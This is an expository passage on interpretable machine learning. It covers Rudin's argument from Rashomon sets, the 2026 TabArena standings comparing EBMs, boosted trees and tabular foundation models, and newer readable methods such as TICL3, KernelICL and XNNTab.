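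Rudin's reply explains why Breiman may have seen a gap in accuracy, but not why there is none on the FICO data. Logistic regression, which she considers too simple for most purposes, already matched the black boxes on that data, so there must be another reason their extra flexibility didn't improve accuracy.

Rudin also draws on her team's work predicting fires and explosions in New York City manholes from dispatchers' notes and cable records going back to the 1880s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. But power engineers could read the logistic regression and point out mistakes, and correcting the data improved accuracy more than any change of algorithm. Rudin contrasts such experience with a chart from DARPA, the American defence research agency, which shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become more explainable. The chart is not based on data,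 and its axes have no units. The manhole project is good evidence for using a readable model during development, but weaker evidence for deploying one, since a black box could also have been trained on the corrected data.

### The Rashomon set and ratio

Rudin's explanation for the lack of an accuracy gap starts from Breiman's observation, in the same 2001 paper, that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

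The FICO models predict about equally well but rely on different features. Rudin and colleagues scrambled one feature at a time and measured how much each model's loss rose. Scrambling an external risk estimate raised the loss of boosted trees by 18% but that of logistic regression by only 2%. Logistic regression relied most on how much of their revolving credit people were using, which the additive risk model hardly used.

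Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, give the idea a formal definition. Let F be a class of models, L̂(f) the average training loss of a model f, and f̂ the model in F with the lowest training loss. The Rashomon set is

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ }

where θ is a margin that the analyst chooses. If the loss is the share of cases misclassified and θ is 0.01, the set holds every model within one percentage point of the best. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that is this good:

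Rashomon ratio = size of R(F, θ) / size of F

Size means the number of models if the class is finite and a volume if it is continuous. The researchers call a ratio large when it is large compared with those for other datasets, but even the large ratios are tiny. For decision trees of depth seven, a large ratio was around 10⁻³⁷ percent and a small one was 10⁻⁴⁰ percent or less.

The argument from this definition to a simple and accurate model has five steps:

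1. Noise in the outcomes raises the variance of the loss.
2. A higher variance makes training error a worse guide to test error.
3. Analysts notice this in validation and switch to a simpler class of models.
4. In a simpler class, a larger share of the models is nearly as good as the best one.
5. If the set of good models is large enough to contain a ball of functions, and simple functions lie close to complex ones, the set contains a simple model.

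### From noise to a simpler class

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* sets out the first four steps. The first is that noise in the recorded outcomes raises the variance of a model's loss. If a model misclassifies 10% of cases, its loss on a case is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Flipping each recorded outcome with probability 0.2 raises the model's error to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26 and the variance to 0.26 × 0.74 ≈ 0.19. The paper proves that random flips of this kind always raise the variance, and that several more realistic kinds of noise do too.

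The second step relies on a bound. With probability at least 1 − α, every model in the set of truly good models satisfies

test error − training error ≤ (2/3n)·log(N/α) + √((2σ²/n)·log(N/α))

where n is the number of training rows, N the number of good models and σ² the largest variance of the loss among them. With 2,000 rows, 24 million good models and α = 0.05, raising the variance from 0.09 to 0.19 raises the bound from 0.049 to 0.069. A higher limit doesn't prove that the actual difference grows, but experiments support the step. On four real datasets, added noise widened the difference between training and validation accuracy for trees of a fixed depth.

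The third step is about what analysts do. In the same experiments, cross-validation led to shallower trees, and to boosted ensembles with fewer trees, as the noise increased. The second result reveals a weakness, because analysts can restrict their models in response to noise without making them interpretable. A boosted model with 50 trees, for example, is simpler than one with 200, but nobody can read either.

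For the fourth step, the researchers computed Rashomon ratios for trees of depth one to seven on 14 datasets and for linear models with one to four features on six. The ratios fell as the classes became more complex. Adding depth increases the number of bad trees faster than the number of good ones, because good trees have many bad extensions and bad trees have few good ones. But the ratio compares each model with the best in its own class, and that best model may be poor. For example, if a class contains only "always yes" and "always no", both models are wrong half the time on balanced data, so the ratio is 1 even though both are useless. A high ratio therefore can't show that the simpler class is accurate, and only the validation in step three can.

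The paper also proposes that noise directly enlarges the set of good models. This is expected for yes-or-no outcomes because flipping them with probability ρ multiplies the true difference in error between any two models by 1 − 2ρ. At ρ = 0.2, a difference of five percentage points becomes three, so more models fall within a fixed margin of the best. In experiments on 12 datasets with up to a quarter of the labels flipped, the number of good trees rose on average. The paper acknowledges that the evidence linking noise to the size of the set comes mostly from experiments like these, and that it is unclear how far the results extend to other losses.

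### Packing simple models into the set

The fifth step can be pictured geometrically. Each model in a complex class is a point, and the distance between two points measures how much their predictions differ. The good models form a region. Suppose that every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ. Then any ball of radius δ centred on a complex model contains a simple model. The packing number is the largest number of these balls that fit inside the region with their centres at least 2δ apart, so that they don't overlap. Each ball contains a different simple model, so the region contains at least as many simple models as balls. A larger region has a higher packing number and therefore more simple models.

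Semenova and colleagues' theorem also requires a smooth loss, meaning that moving a model a distance δ changes its loss by at most Kδ for some constant K. Otherwise a simple model could make nearly the same predictions as a good one and still have a much higher loss.

Points systems make a good example, since they are linear models with whole-number weights. Let

y = 1.4x₁ + 0.6x₂ + noise

where x₁ and x₂ are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. With plenty of data, the squared error of a formula w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ exceeds the lowest possible error by (w₁ − 1.4)² + (w₂ − 0.6)². The Rashomon set is therefore a disc of radius √θ around the point (1.4, 0.6). No point in the plane is more than 0.71 from one with whole-number coordinates, so any disc of that radius, which corresponds to θ = 0.5, contains a points system. Here the nearest is x₁ + x₂, which adds 0.32 to the squared error.

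If the noise has variance 1, that is a 32% increase in error. If the noise has variance 10, it is 3.2%, which an analyst might accept for a formula that anyone can compute mentally. But the disc is the same size in both cases. Semenova and colleagues prove that for least squares the volume of the Rashomon set depends only on the features, so noise in the outcomes cannot enlarge the set of models within a fixed margin of the best loss. The disc grows only if the analyst defines the margin as a percentage of the best loss, which Rudin and colleagues allow in their 2021 survey.

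The assumption that simple models lie close to complex ones also matters more than the packing picture suggests. The best complex model is in the Rashomon set, so by assumption it has a simple neighbour within δ. Smoothness then guarantees that this neighbour's loss is at most Kδ higher. If θ is at least Kδ, the set contains a simple model regardless of how noisy the data are or how large the set is. The size of the set affects whether it contains a simple model only when simple models are too thinly spread for this guarantee. In that case, it helps if the loss is flat around the good models, so that moving a distance δ raises the loss by less than Kδ.

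How closely a simple model can match a complex one depends on the problem. Rudin and colleagues argue that shallow trees approximate deeper ones and that any boosted ensemble is equivalent to a single deeper tree, though that tree can be enormous. Semenova and colleagues list approximation results, including one for functions that are constant on each cell of a fixed grid. The guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of cells and d the number of features. With FICO's 23 features, halving that error would take 2²³, or about 8.4 million, times as many cells. A seven-leaf tree can come close to a complex model only if most of the features hardly matter or duplicate each other. That may be true of credit records, but it does not follow from the theorem.

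Semenova and colleagues also prove a version that depends more directly on the size of the set, treating the simple class as a random sample from the complex one. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, a sample of 526 is enough to guarantee, with 99% probability, that the best simple model has near-optimal accuracy. The researchers call this example artificial. Sparse trees are not a random sample of all models, and they could all lie far from the good ones.

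### Where the argument holds

Semenova and colleagues tested the theory on 38 public classification datasets, most with 15 to 25 features. They fitted logistic regression, CART, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines, and estimated each dataset's Rashomon ratio by sampling 250,000 trees of depth seven per fold. All five methods performed similarly on every dataset with a large ratio. They also performed similarly on some datasets with small ratios, so a small ratio doesn't imply that the methods will differ in performance.

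"Similarly" meant within about five percentage points, which is a wide margin, since many of the gaps people argue about are smaller. All seven FICO models fell within that margin, although the random forest was four points less accurate than the best. The test still supports running several standard algorithms first, which takes little effort, and searching for a readable model if their accuracy is similar.

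The argument from noise doesn't apply when the input nearly determines the outcome. If a photograph contains a chair, the correct label is always "chair". When a complicated function produces labels without noise, very few models can reproduce them, and the Rashomon set may be tiny. Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate vision and language for this reason. The same reasoning applies to post-hoc explanations, because a black box's outputs are noiseless labels from a complicated function. A simple model trained to imitate those outputs usually loses accuracy, though one trained on the real outcomes may not.

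Simple models can also do well on data with little noise. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has almost no noise, and nearly every method classifies it well because the digits are so different from each other.

Noise alone also doesn't guarantee that a simple model will match a black box. Deaths in intensive care are hard to predict, but on the MIMIC-II records discussed earlier, a random forest had an AUC 0.026 higher than an EBM without pairwise terms. The forest probably had enough patients to learn interactions despite the noise, as the lookup table did with 800 rows in the worked example. The outcome depends on the amount of noise relative to the amount of data. Rudin's statement that complex networks can't make a dent in noisy problems is therefore too strong, and benchmarks covering dozens of tabular datasets test it better than two favourable ones.

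A simple model can also come close to a black box on some image problems where the outcome is uncertain. One example is predicting from a mammogram whether a woman will develop breast cancer within a few years. According to INFORMS, Rudin's team found that a black box making this prediction relied heavily on differences between the left and right breasts. The team then replaced the model's opaque parts with an explicit comparison of the two sides. The resulting model was much simpler and performed nearly as well.

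### Finding the simple model

A simple model can be hard to find even when it has been proven to exist. Finding the best sparse tree, rule list or points system can be NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, and for some versions no known algorithm efficiently finds even a good approximation. Rudin says checking every possible rule list for a fairly small dataset might take a modern laptop until the end of the universe. CORELS found the arrest rules in under a minute because it uses theorems to rule out huge groups of lists without examining them. On the FICO data, the seven-leaf tree took 8.1 seconds and the sparse GAM took 3.15 seconds.

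Trees are harder to optimise than additive models. One remedy is to fit a black box of boosted trees first, then restrict the search to the splits that appear in it. Rudin and colleagues recommend starting with a black box in any case, to establish how accurate a readable model needs to be. They also warn against judging readable models by old software. In one study they cite, CART rarely produced a tree in the Rashomon set, even after many runs on different subsamples.

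Rudin admits that readable models take considerable effort from analysts and subject experts as well as computing time, and that many organisations employ nobody with the right training. She argues that for high-stakes decisions this effort costs less than a flawed model would.

### Short but not intuitive

The arrest rules are short enough to memorise, but oddly, they can predict a higher risk for a woman when she is older, even if her record is the same. The list predicts no arrest for a 20-year-old woman with three prior offences, because the first rule covers only men, the second starts at age 21 and the third requires more than three offences. If nothing else changes, the prediction switches to arrest when she turns 21 and back to no arrest when she turns 24. For men, the list never predicts a higher risk at an older age with the same record.

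A criminologist would not have written the rules this way. The list may lack a separate rule for young women only because the penalty λ discourages longer lists, whereas the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data reflected how hospitals treated patients. The flaw is at least visible to anyone who reads the list. Rudin and colleagues say that users are rarely satisfied with their first readable model because they can see what is wrong with it.

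Their remedy is to compute the Rashomon set and let people choose from it. An algorithm called TreeFARMS lists every sparse tree whose training error plus size penalty is close to the minimum. For the COMPAS data, the researchers display 1,365 such trees in an interactive tool. A user could discard every tree in which risk rises with age, or pick the fairest of those that remain, without refitting. Rudin considers such constraints part of what makes a model interpretable. She says that no single definition of interpretability suits every field, and that fewer terms often help because people can handle only about seven things at once.

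Having hundreds of good models also limits what anyone can learn from one of them. The FICO models differ in which features matter, and the Florida GAMs described earlier had nearly equal AUCs even though some showed a strong effect of race and others almost none. Reading a single model shows how it reaches its predictions, but learning which factors drive defaults or arrests requires other evidence. Rudin recommends against using any single model for that purpose.

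### A question of technique or of values

In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz argue that a real trade-off between accuracy and interpretability needs two conditions. It must be impossible to have both, and the choice must be hard because each option is better in some respect and neither is better overall. If the task is specified well enough, they argue, one of these conditions often fails for purely technical or scientific reasons. They disagree with the many philosophers of science who hold that only a moral or social judgement can settle which to give up when accuracy and interpretability conflict.

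A model can be both accurate and interpretable when the data consist of meaningful features and a readable model matches the black box. Grote and Buchholz use COMPAS as their example and describe it as a complex machine-learning model, but by Rudin's account it is not one. FICO would have been a better example. The choice between accuracy and interpretability can also be easy when one clearly matters more. Their example of this is AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its purpose is to produce accurate hypotheses that laboratories can check, so Grote and Buchholz conclude that researchers should use whichever model predicts best.

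They add that nobody has proved the trade-off exists, whereas an impossibility theorem shows that two statistical definitions of fairness conflict. A proof would be difficult because interpretability, unlike accuracy, has no precise definition. The closest result is the one described earlier from Dziugaite and colleagues, that restricting the available models can never improve the best of them. It doesn't establish whether the restriction lowers accuracy on a particular dataset.

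Grote and Buchholz's argument works well for FICO, where interpretability didn't require giving up accuracy. It is less convincing where the two conflict. The AlphaFold case depends on a prior decision that prediction is the goal, and scientists who care more about how proteins fold could decide otherwise. Grote and Buchholz also discuss a network that classifies breast lesions by comparing them with typical examples, and they say its accuracy is close to the state of the art. Even a small gap means some additional wrong diagnoses, and someone has to decide whether a process people can follow is worth them.

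Rudin's policy proposals raise the same difficulty. She suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid black boxes wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder rule would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Under the stricter rule, a regulator must decide how close counts as equal, which amounts to choosing θ. For FICO, almost any choice would give the same result. For intensive-care patients, a margin of 0.03 in AUC would ban the random forest and a margin of 0.02 would allow it, and the theory of Rashomon sets doesn't determine which margin is right.

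## The gap across 51 tabular datasets in 2026 and attempts to close it

Readable models did well on pneumonia deaths and loan defaults, but a few such cases can't show how common the accuracy gap is. *TabArena*, a public benchmark for tabular data, covers 51 datasets. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) selected them from 1,053 datasets used in earlier research, leaving out duplicates, tables derived from images, tables generated by a formula, and tables for which a random split into training and test rows would be unrealistic. The task is classification (predicting a category) in 38 of the datasets and regression (predicting a number) in 13. Each dataset has between 500 and 250,000 training rows.

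The standings change as people submit new methods. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists the 99 entries in the October 2026 standings. Many methods appear three times: with default settings, with the best of about 200 settings ("tuned"), and as a weighted average of models with different settings ("tuned and ensembled").

### Elo and improvability

TabArena ranks methods by Elo, a rating system known from chess. The difference between two ratings gives the chance that one method predicts better than the other on a dataset:

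P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

An Elo lead of 400 points means ten expected wins for every loss. Erickson and colleagues fixed the scale by giving a random forest with default settings a rating of 1000. Elo ratings don't reflect the size of a win or loss, so a method that always loses by 0.001 in AUC gets as low a rating as one that always loses by 0.1.

Improvability measures the margin. It is the percentage by which the best method's error lies below a given method's error, averaged over the datasets. Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues (2026), in *TabFM*, give the formula:

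improvability = average of (1 − error of the best method / error of this method)

The error is 1 − AUC for yes-or-no outcomes, root mean squared error for numeric outcomes, and log-loss for outcomes with more than two categories. Log-loss is high when a model gives the correct category a low probability. A method that was the best on every dataset would score 0%.

### The October 2026 standings

The table shows the leading entry and the tuned and ensembled versions of four older methods. Kumo-Tabular is a tabular foundation model, a pretrained network explained below. LightGBM is a widely used program for boosted trees. The readable methods are linear models and the EBM, the additive model that Caruana and colleagues used to predict pneumonia risk.

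| Method | Elo, all 51 | Improvability, all 51 | Elo, classification | Improvability, classification | Elo, regression | Improvability, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 1957 | 4.4% | 1920 | 5.7% | 2395 | 0.7% |
| LightGBM | 1410 | 17.1% | 1416 | 19.3% | 1514 | 10.6% |
| EBM | 1254 | 20.6% | 1302 | 22.1% | 1150 | 16.4% |
| Random forest | 1173 | 22.7% | 1185 | 25.0% | 1183 | 15.9% |
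| Linear models | 988 | 33.8% | 1070 | 32.1% | 435 | 38.7% |

Overall, the EBM is more accurate than a random forest but less accurate than LightGBM, which has a 71% chance of beating it on a given dataset. Kumo-Tabular has a 98% chance. On regression, the EBM is rated 33 points below the random forest, but with only 13 datasets that difference is well within the margin of error. The three linear entries rank last on regression, below a default nearest-neighbour method that looks up the most similar training rows and has a rating of 655.

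### How much a 20% improvability matters

Improvability is a percentage of a model's error, so the EBM's 20.6% can amount to a small difference in AUC. If the EBM has an AUC of 0.90 on a yes-or-no task, its error is 0.10. Cutting that error by 20.6% leaves about 0.08, which raises the AUC to 0.92. On the same task, the linear models' improvability of 33.8% would mean a rise from 0.88 to 0.92.

Each model is also compared with an unusually strong baseline, the best of the 99 entries on each dataset, which can be identified only from the test results. No single model matches that baseline on every dataset, and even Kumo-Tabular falls 4.4% short of it. If the best entry on a dataset has an AUC of 0.92, the classification averages in the table correspond to AUCs of 0.915 for Kumo-Tabular, 0.901 for LightGBM, 0.897 for the EBM and 0.882 for linear models. Out of 1,000 pairs of one positive and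 one negative case, Kumo-Tabular would rank about 18 more correctly than the EBM, and LightGBM three or four more.

For regression, the percentages make the difference look smaller than it is on the R² scale because they compare root mean squared errors. The best entry's root mean squared error is 16.4% lower than the EBM's, which means its squared error is 30% lower. If the EBM has an R² of 0.80, the best entry has about 0.86. The 38.7% gap between the linear models and the best entry corresponds to a 62% reduction in squared error, enough to raise R² from 0.50 to 0.81.

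The accuracy gap on ordinary tabular data is too consistent to be due to chance. On a classification task, an EBM trails the strongest network by about 0.02 in AUC, which is roughly the variation between test folds on the FICO data. Many users would never notice this difference. But a linear formula for a numerical outcome can miss much of the information in the features.

### What ensembling does to a readable model

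The EBM's rating of 1254 is for a weighted average of EBMs with different settings. Even the default entry averages eight models, each fitted with a different eighth of the training rows left out. Whether a person can still read the ensemble depends on what it averages.

For regression, an average of EBMs is still an EBM. Adding two sums of curves gives another sum of curves, so an analyst can average the age curves into one age curve, do the same for every other feature, and plot the result. The averaged model may have more heat maps than each original EBM, because two EBMs can select different pairs of features.

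For classification, the same trick works if the ensemble averages the scores before converting them to probabilities. If it averages the probabilities, as ensembles commonly do, the result is no longer additive. Suppose one model uses only feature A and predicts 0.9 when A is present and 0.5 when it is absent, and a second model does the same with feature B. Their average is 0.5 with neither feature, 0.7 with one and 0.9 with both. On the scale of the score s, these are 0, 0.85 and 2.20, so A adds 0.85 when B is absent and 1.35 when B is present. The average therefore contains an interaction that neither model has, and no plot of A alone can show it.

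Other readable model families lose more of their readability when averaged. An average of eight small trees isn't a small tree, and an average of eight sparse formulas includes every feature that any of them used.

Tuning and ensembling add little accuracy, at least for EBMs. The default entry has an Elo of 1192 and an improvability of 22.2%, compared with 1220 and 21.2% after tuning and 1254 and 20.6% after tuning and ensembling. An analyst who wants a single set of curves gives up one or two points of improvability, and perhaps slightly more, because every EBM in the standings uses the eightfold averaging.

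### Why the foundation models lead

A tabular foundation model is a network that its developers train once, mostly on artificial tables, and then apply to new tables without changing its weights. Cheng and colleagues describe the training of their own model, TabAbax, which builds on an earlier one called TabICLv2:

1. A program draws a random diagram of causes and effects, assigns a random function to each link, and generates a table from it. Some of the variables become features and one becomes the outcome.
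2. The network receives all the rows but only some of the outcomes, and learns to predict the missing ones.
3. After many such tables, the user supplies a real one, with outcomes for the training rows and none for the new cases. The network predicts the missing outcomes in the same way.

The network's first layers compress each row into a list of numbers, called its representation. Later layers compute how much each labelled row should influence the prediction for a new row. TabAbax has about 29 million weights and Kong and colleagues' TabFM has about 400 million, so nobody can read either calculation.

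But their opacity doesn't explain most of their lead. LightGBM is also a black box, yet it closes only 3.5 of the 16.2 points of improvability between the EBM and Kumo-Tabular. Boosted trees can represent complicated interactions if they have enough data, so most of their gap to Kumo-Tabular is probably fitting error. Pretraining reduces that error by building in expectations about what tables usually look like, so the network needs fewer rows to find a pattern.

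For regression, an experiment by Cheng and colleagues supports this explanation. They kept TabICLv2's design and improved only the artificial tables it was trained on. Its regression Elo rose from 1688 to 1916, and its improvability fell from 6.4% to 4.1%. The same change had almost no effect on classification, where most of the gain came from changes to the network's design.

The distance between the EBM and LightGBM is therefore a better, though imperfect, estimate of the accuracy lost to the additive form. An EBM may have a lower fitting error than LightGBM, which would hide part of this loss. On regression, the distance is 5.8 of the 15.7 points, a larger share than on classification, which suggests that interactions matter more in regression.

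The program that generates the pretraining tables discards those whose outcome is too hard to predict from the features. Cheng and colleagues warn that this may make their model worse on real data with weak signals. Rudin and colleagues expect simple models to do well on such data, so an average over 51 datasets may overstate the networks' advantage on, say, criminal records.

### Different rivals, different verdicts

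In the same standings, there is almost no gap between the models at default settings. The EBM has an Elo of 1192, LightGBM 1184, and XGBoost, another program for boosted trees, 1209. Tuning raises LightGBM to 1368 but the EBM only to 1220.

The measured accuracy gap between EBMs and the best models has also grown over time, because other models have improved, not because EBMs have become less accurate. In Chang and colleagues' 2021 comparison, EBMs were about as accurate as boosted trees, which were then among the strongest methods for tables. When Erickson and colleagues launched TabArena in 2025, neural networks had caught up with boosted trees if given time for tuning and ensembling, and foundation models were ahead on smaller datasets. By October 2026, foundation models held the top 19 places.

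An entry's improvability depends on the other entries in the pool, because a better new entry raises the figure for all the others. Results from different standings are therefore not comparable. On the same 13 regression datasets, TabICLv2 has an improvability of 4.9% in the pool of 67 entries that Kong and colleagues used and 6.4% in the October pool of 99.

The size of the gap also depends on the choice of datasets. Cheng and colleagues also report results from BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets that includes tasks where the test rows come from a later period or from different groups than the training rows. On its 98 classification datasets, linear models trail random forests by only 13 Elo points, compared with 115 on TabArena. One possible reason is that some patterns carry over too weakly to new conditions, as Lin and colleagues found. But BeyondArena also differs in other ways,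 such as having more text columns, so the cause is uncertain. On regression, linear models come last on BeyondArena as well.

### Readable models against each other

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* covers more datasets than either benchmark, with 137 for regression and 79 for classification. It includes no black-box models, so it can't measure the accuracy gap, but it shows where the choice of readable model matters. The researchers tested nine regression methods and seven classification methods, and they limited tree depth to six to keep the trees readable.

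The ranking of methods was stable in regression. EBMs were the most accurate, followed by symbolic regression (which searches for a short algebraic formula), an additive model whose curves come from neural networks, and linear regression with polynomial terms. Ordinary linear models, decision trees and nearest neighbours were the least accurate. Measurable properties of a dataset, such as how far the outcome departs from a straight-line relationship, predicted quite well how two methods would compare. The top three also remained the most accurate when the researchers trained the models without one quarter of the range of outcomes and tested them on that quarter.

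In classification there was no such ranking. EBMs were slightly better than the rest, and naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each category, was worse. The other five methods overlapped, and no property of the datasets predicted which of them would win. The researchers got the same result with their main measure, which considered only the final yes or no, and with one that grades the probabilities. In TabArena, however, linear models are well behind EBMs on classification, so differences exist on average even if no dependable order appeared across 79 datasets.

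In this study, trees from the optimising algorithm GOSDT were much smaller than ordinary trees, and so easier to read, but they were slightly less accurate and took about 100 times as long to fit. This complicates Rudin's reply to Breiman that Breiman's trees did badly because CART could not find the best ones, since better optimisation did not improve accuracy here.

The study also describes a GAM-focused comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but notes that the comparison used a narrow selection of datasets. TabArena gives that conclusion some support when the comparison is with a random forest or boosted trees at default settings. EBMs do a little worse than tuned boosted trees, and the conclusion no longer holds against the foundation models of 2026.

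### TICL3: a new linear formula for every case

If foundation models lead mainly because of lower fitting error, a readable formula might benefit from learning from their predictions instead of the raw outcomes. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) applies this idea in a method called TICL3, which uses TabICLv2 as the foundation model. For classification, it works as follows.

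1. The network estimates the probability of each category for every training row. It does this in five batches, so that it never has access to a row's own outcome.
2. A linear model with a penalty on large and unnecessary weights learns to reproduce those probabilities from the original features. All cases share this model.
3. When a new case arrives, the network computes its representation, and the method finds the 400 training rows whose representations are most similar. The closest rows get the most weight.
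4. A second linear model, fitted to those rows only, predicts what the shared model got wrong.
5. The method adds the two models together.

The score for a category is then

s = b + (p₁ + d₁)x₁ + (p₂ + d₂)x₂ + … + (pₖ + dₖ)xₖ

where the weights p are the same for everyone, and the corrections d and the baseline b are specific to the case. The method limits each score to between 0 and 1 and rescales the scores so that they add up to 1.

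Eisenberg and colleagues compared the methods on four collections of classification datasets, which give 386 evaluations in total. The table shows average accuracy.

| Method | CC-18 (69 datasets) | TabArena (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 87.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 83.9% |
| TICL3 | 85.6% | 87.7% | 81.7% | 83.3% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 84.9% | 86.6% | 79.9% | 82.4% |
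| EBM | 84.0% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 82.5% |
| Logistic regression | 76.4% | 80.6% | 73.8% | 78.0% |

Over all 386 evaluations, TICL3 was 1.1 percentage points less accurate than TabICLv2, and the EBM was about 3.5 points less accurate than TabICLv2, so TICL3 closed roughly two thirds of the EBM's gap. TICL3 beat CatBoost in 266 of the evaluations. On 119 regression datasets, its typical error was 0.515 standard deviations of the outcome, compared with 0.479 for TabICLv2, 0.537 for CatBoost and 0.601 for the EBM.

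These results might be less favorable on larger datasets, because the researchers used at most 1,600 training rows per dataset and pretraining helps most with so few rows. TICL3's gap to the leader is also larger than 1.1 points, because TabICLv2 is no longer the strongest network. It came 16th in the October standings, with an Elo of 1561.

Most of the accuracy comes from the local correction. On ten datasets, the shared model alone was 76.1% accurate and the combination 89.9%. The local model alone reached 90.2%, but in about a third of cases it gave every feature a weight of zero, which left those predictions unexplained. Adding the shared model therefore improved readability without improving accuracy. It is the only part that a person could check once for all cases.

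TICL3 gives every patient a different formula, so a doctor can check the formula for the patient at hand but can't approve the model as a whole. The 1990s pneumonia team, by contrast, could have found the asthma fault by looking at one weight.

The network's step remains unreadable. The network supplies the probabilities that both linear models imitate, and its representations determine which 400 rows count as similar. A feature can therefore affect the prediction even if its weight is zero. Suppose TICL3 were applied to the pneumonia records for a patient with asthma. The network might select mostly other patients with asthma, nearly all of whom survived. The baseline b would then be low, and the formula would predict a low risk without any weight on asthma, so an analyst who set that weight to zero would not change the prediction.

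This happened with a faster version of TICL3, which fits local formulas in advance and blends them for each new case. On real data, 43.8% of its blended formulas gave every feature a weight of zero for the predicted category, so those predictions depended only on which formulas the network had selected. The faster version still averaged 85.5% accuracy on CC-18.

Eisenberg and colleagues prove a limit on how far the linear score can stray from the network's prediction. With their settings it is

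difference ≤ D × (1 + r / √0.0075)

where D bounds how much the shared model's errors vary between the case and its neighbours, and r is the distance between the case's features and the neighbours' average. At r = 1 the bracket is already 12.5, so the limit is of little use unless the neighbours resemble the case closely in the original features as well as in the network's representation.

The weights are also an imperfect guide to which features matter, even though they show exactly how the model computes its score. The researchers tested this on four artificial tasks where they knew which features produced the outcome, and each method selected that number of features. TICL3 scored 0.54 on average, where 1 means selecting exactly the right ones. EBMs and logistic regression did worse. LIME, applied to the original TabICLv2, averaged 0.71, although its explanations play no part in any prediction.

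### KernelICL: a weighted vote of past cases

A different repair leaves the features alone and lets the reader inspect the past cases behind a prediction. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, took TabICL, the predecessor of TabICLv2, and replaced its final layers with a weighted average of the training outcomes:

ŷ = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

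One version weights each row in proportion to exp(−γ × distance²), where distance is measured between the network's representations of the row and the new case. A larger γ concentrates the weight on the closest rows. Another version gives equal weight to the k nearest rows and none to the others. Miftachov and colleagues then retrained the whole network on artificial tables so that its representations suited the new final step.

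On 55 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, the versions of KernelICL were 82.8% to 82.9% accurate. TabICL scored 83.1% alone and 83.3% as an ensemble. As a control, the researchers retrained TabICL the same way, but with an ordinary final layer, and it reached 82.9%. Making the last step a weighted average therefore lowered accuracy by at most 0.12 percentage points.

However, a weighted average of thousands of rows is transparent only in a formal sense. Miftachov and colleagues measure how many rows a reader would effectively have to look at with a quantity called perplexity:

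perplexity = exp(−Σ wᵢ log wᵢ)

If five rows share the weight equally, the perplexity is 5. The table applies their average results to a training set of 10,000 rows.

| Final step | Accuracy | Rows to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary final layer | 82.91% | none can be listed |
| Weights that fall with distance | 82.87% | about 2,860 |
| Nearest rows, number tuned for accuracy | 82.79% | about 1,190 |
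| Five nearest rows | 81.28% | 5 |

A person can't realistically look through 1,190 past patients to check one prediction. Checking five is manageable, but using only five lowers accuracy by 1.6 percentage points compared with the ordinary final layer. The accuracy gap is therefore almost gone only if "readable" means that the formula is simple, rather than that a person can review the cases behind a prediction.

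The unreadable step is the representation, which determines how similar two cases are. A doctor can see which five patients the model relied on but not why it chose them. Miftachov and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that the choice is sensible. On a diabetes dataset, KernelICL's five nearest patients were much closer to the new one in glucose and body mass index, the main risk factors, than the neighbours an ordinary nearest-neighbour method found. KernelICL was also more accurate, at 75.3% against 68.8%, though that is a difference of only ten of the 154 test patients.

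The near-tie with TabICL may not hold elsewhere. When Eisenberg and colleagues tested KernelICL on their four collections, the version with distance-based weights was 0.5 to 4.6 points less accurate than TabICLv2. On CC-18 it reached 82.6%, below the EBM's 84.0%. Eisenberg and colleagues used fixed settings, whereas Miftachov and colleagues had tuned γ or k for each dataset. They also compared KernelICL with the newer network, and many of their tasks had more than two categories. Any of these differences could explain the larger gap.

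### XNNTab: rules for a network's hidden features

Both of those methods leave the network's representation unexplained. In *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) try to describe it in words. They first train an ordinary neural network on the table. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, then converts the activity of the last hidden layer into new features, only some of which are active for any one case. The prediction is a weighted sum of these features. To describe each feature, a rule-learning program searches for a short rule that picks out the training rows that activate it most strongly.

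On a census dataset for predicting income, one feature got the rule "not married, below a certain level of education, and capital gains of at most 8,028 dollars". A reader can then see how much that feature raises or lowers the prediction. The rules average between two and three conditions.

Across seven datasets, XNNTab's average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.81. The original network had the same average, so rewriting it did not lower the average score. XGBoost averaged 0.83, decision trees 0.76 and logistic regression 0.58. The comparison with readable models is less informative because Elhadri and colleagues included no EBM and some of the trees were up to 20 levels deep, which makes them hard to read.

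The rules describe the features only partly. The researchers required every training row that matches a rule to activate the feature strongly, but many rows activate the feature without matching the rule. The census rule covers 76% of the rows that activate its feature, and another feature's rule covers only 24%. The program found no rule for some features, but the model uses them anyway. The network still computes which features each row activates, so the rules are a post-hoc explanation of that step, while the rest of the model is a readable sum.

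The sum can also be long. A spam dataset averages about three active features per message, which a person can check quickly, but a forest-type dataset averages 115, more than twice the number of curves in the pneumonia model.

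## Naming bird species through visual concepts

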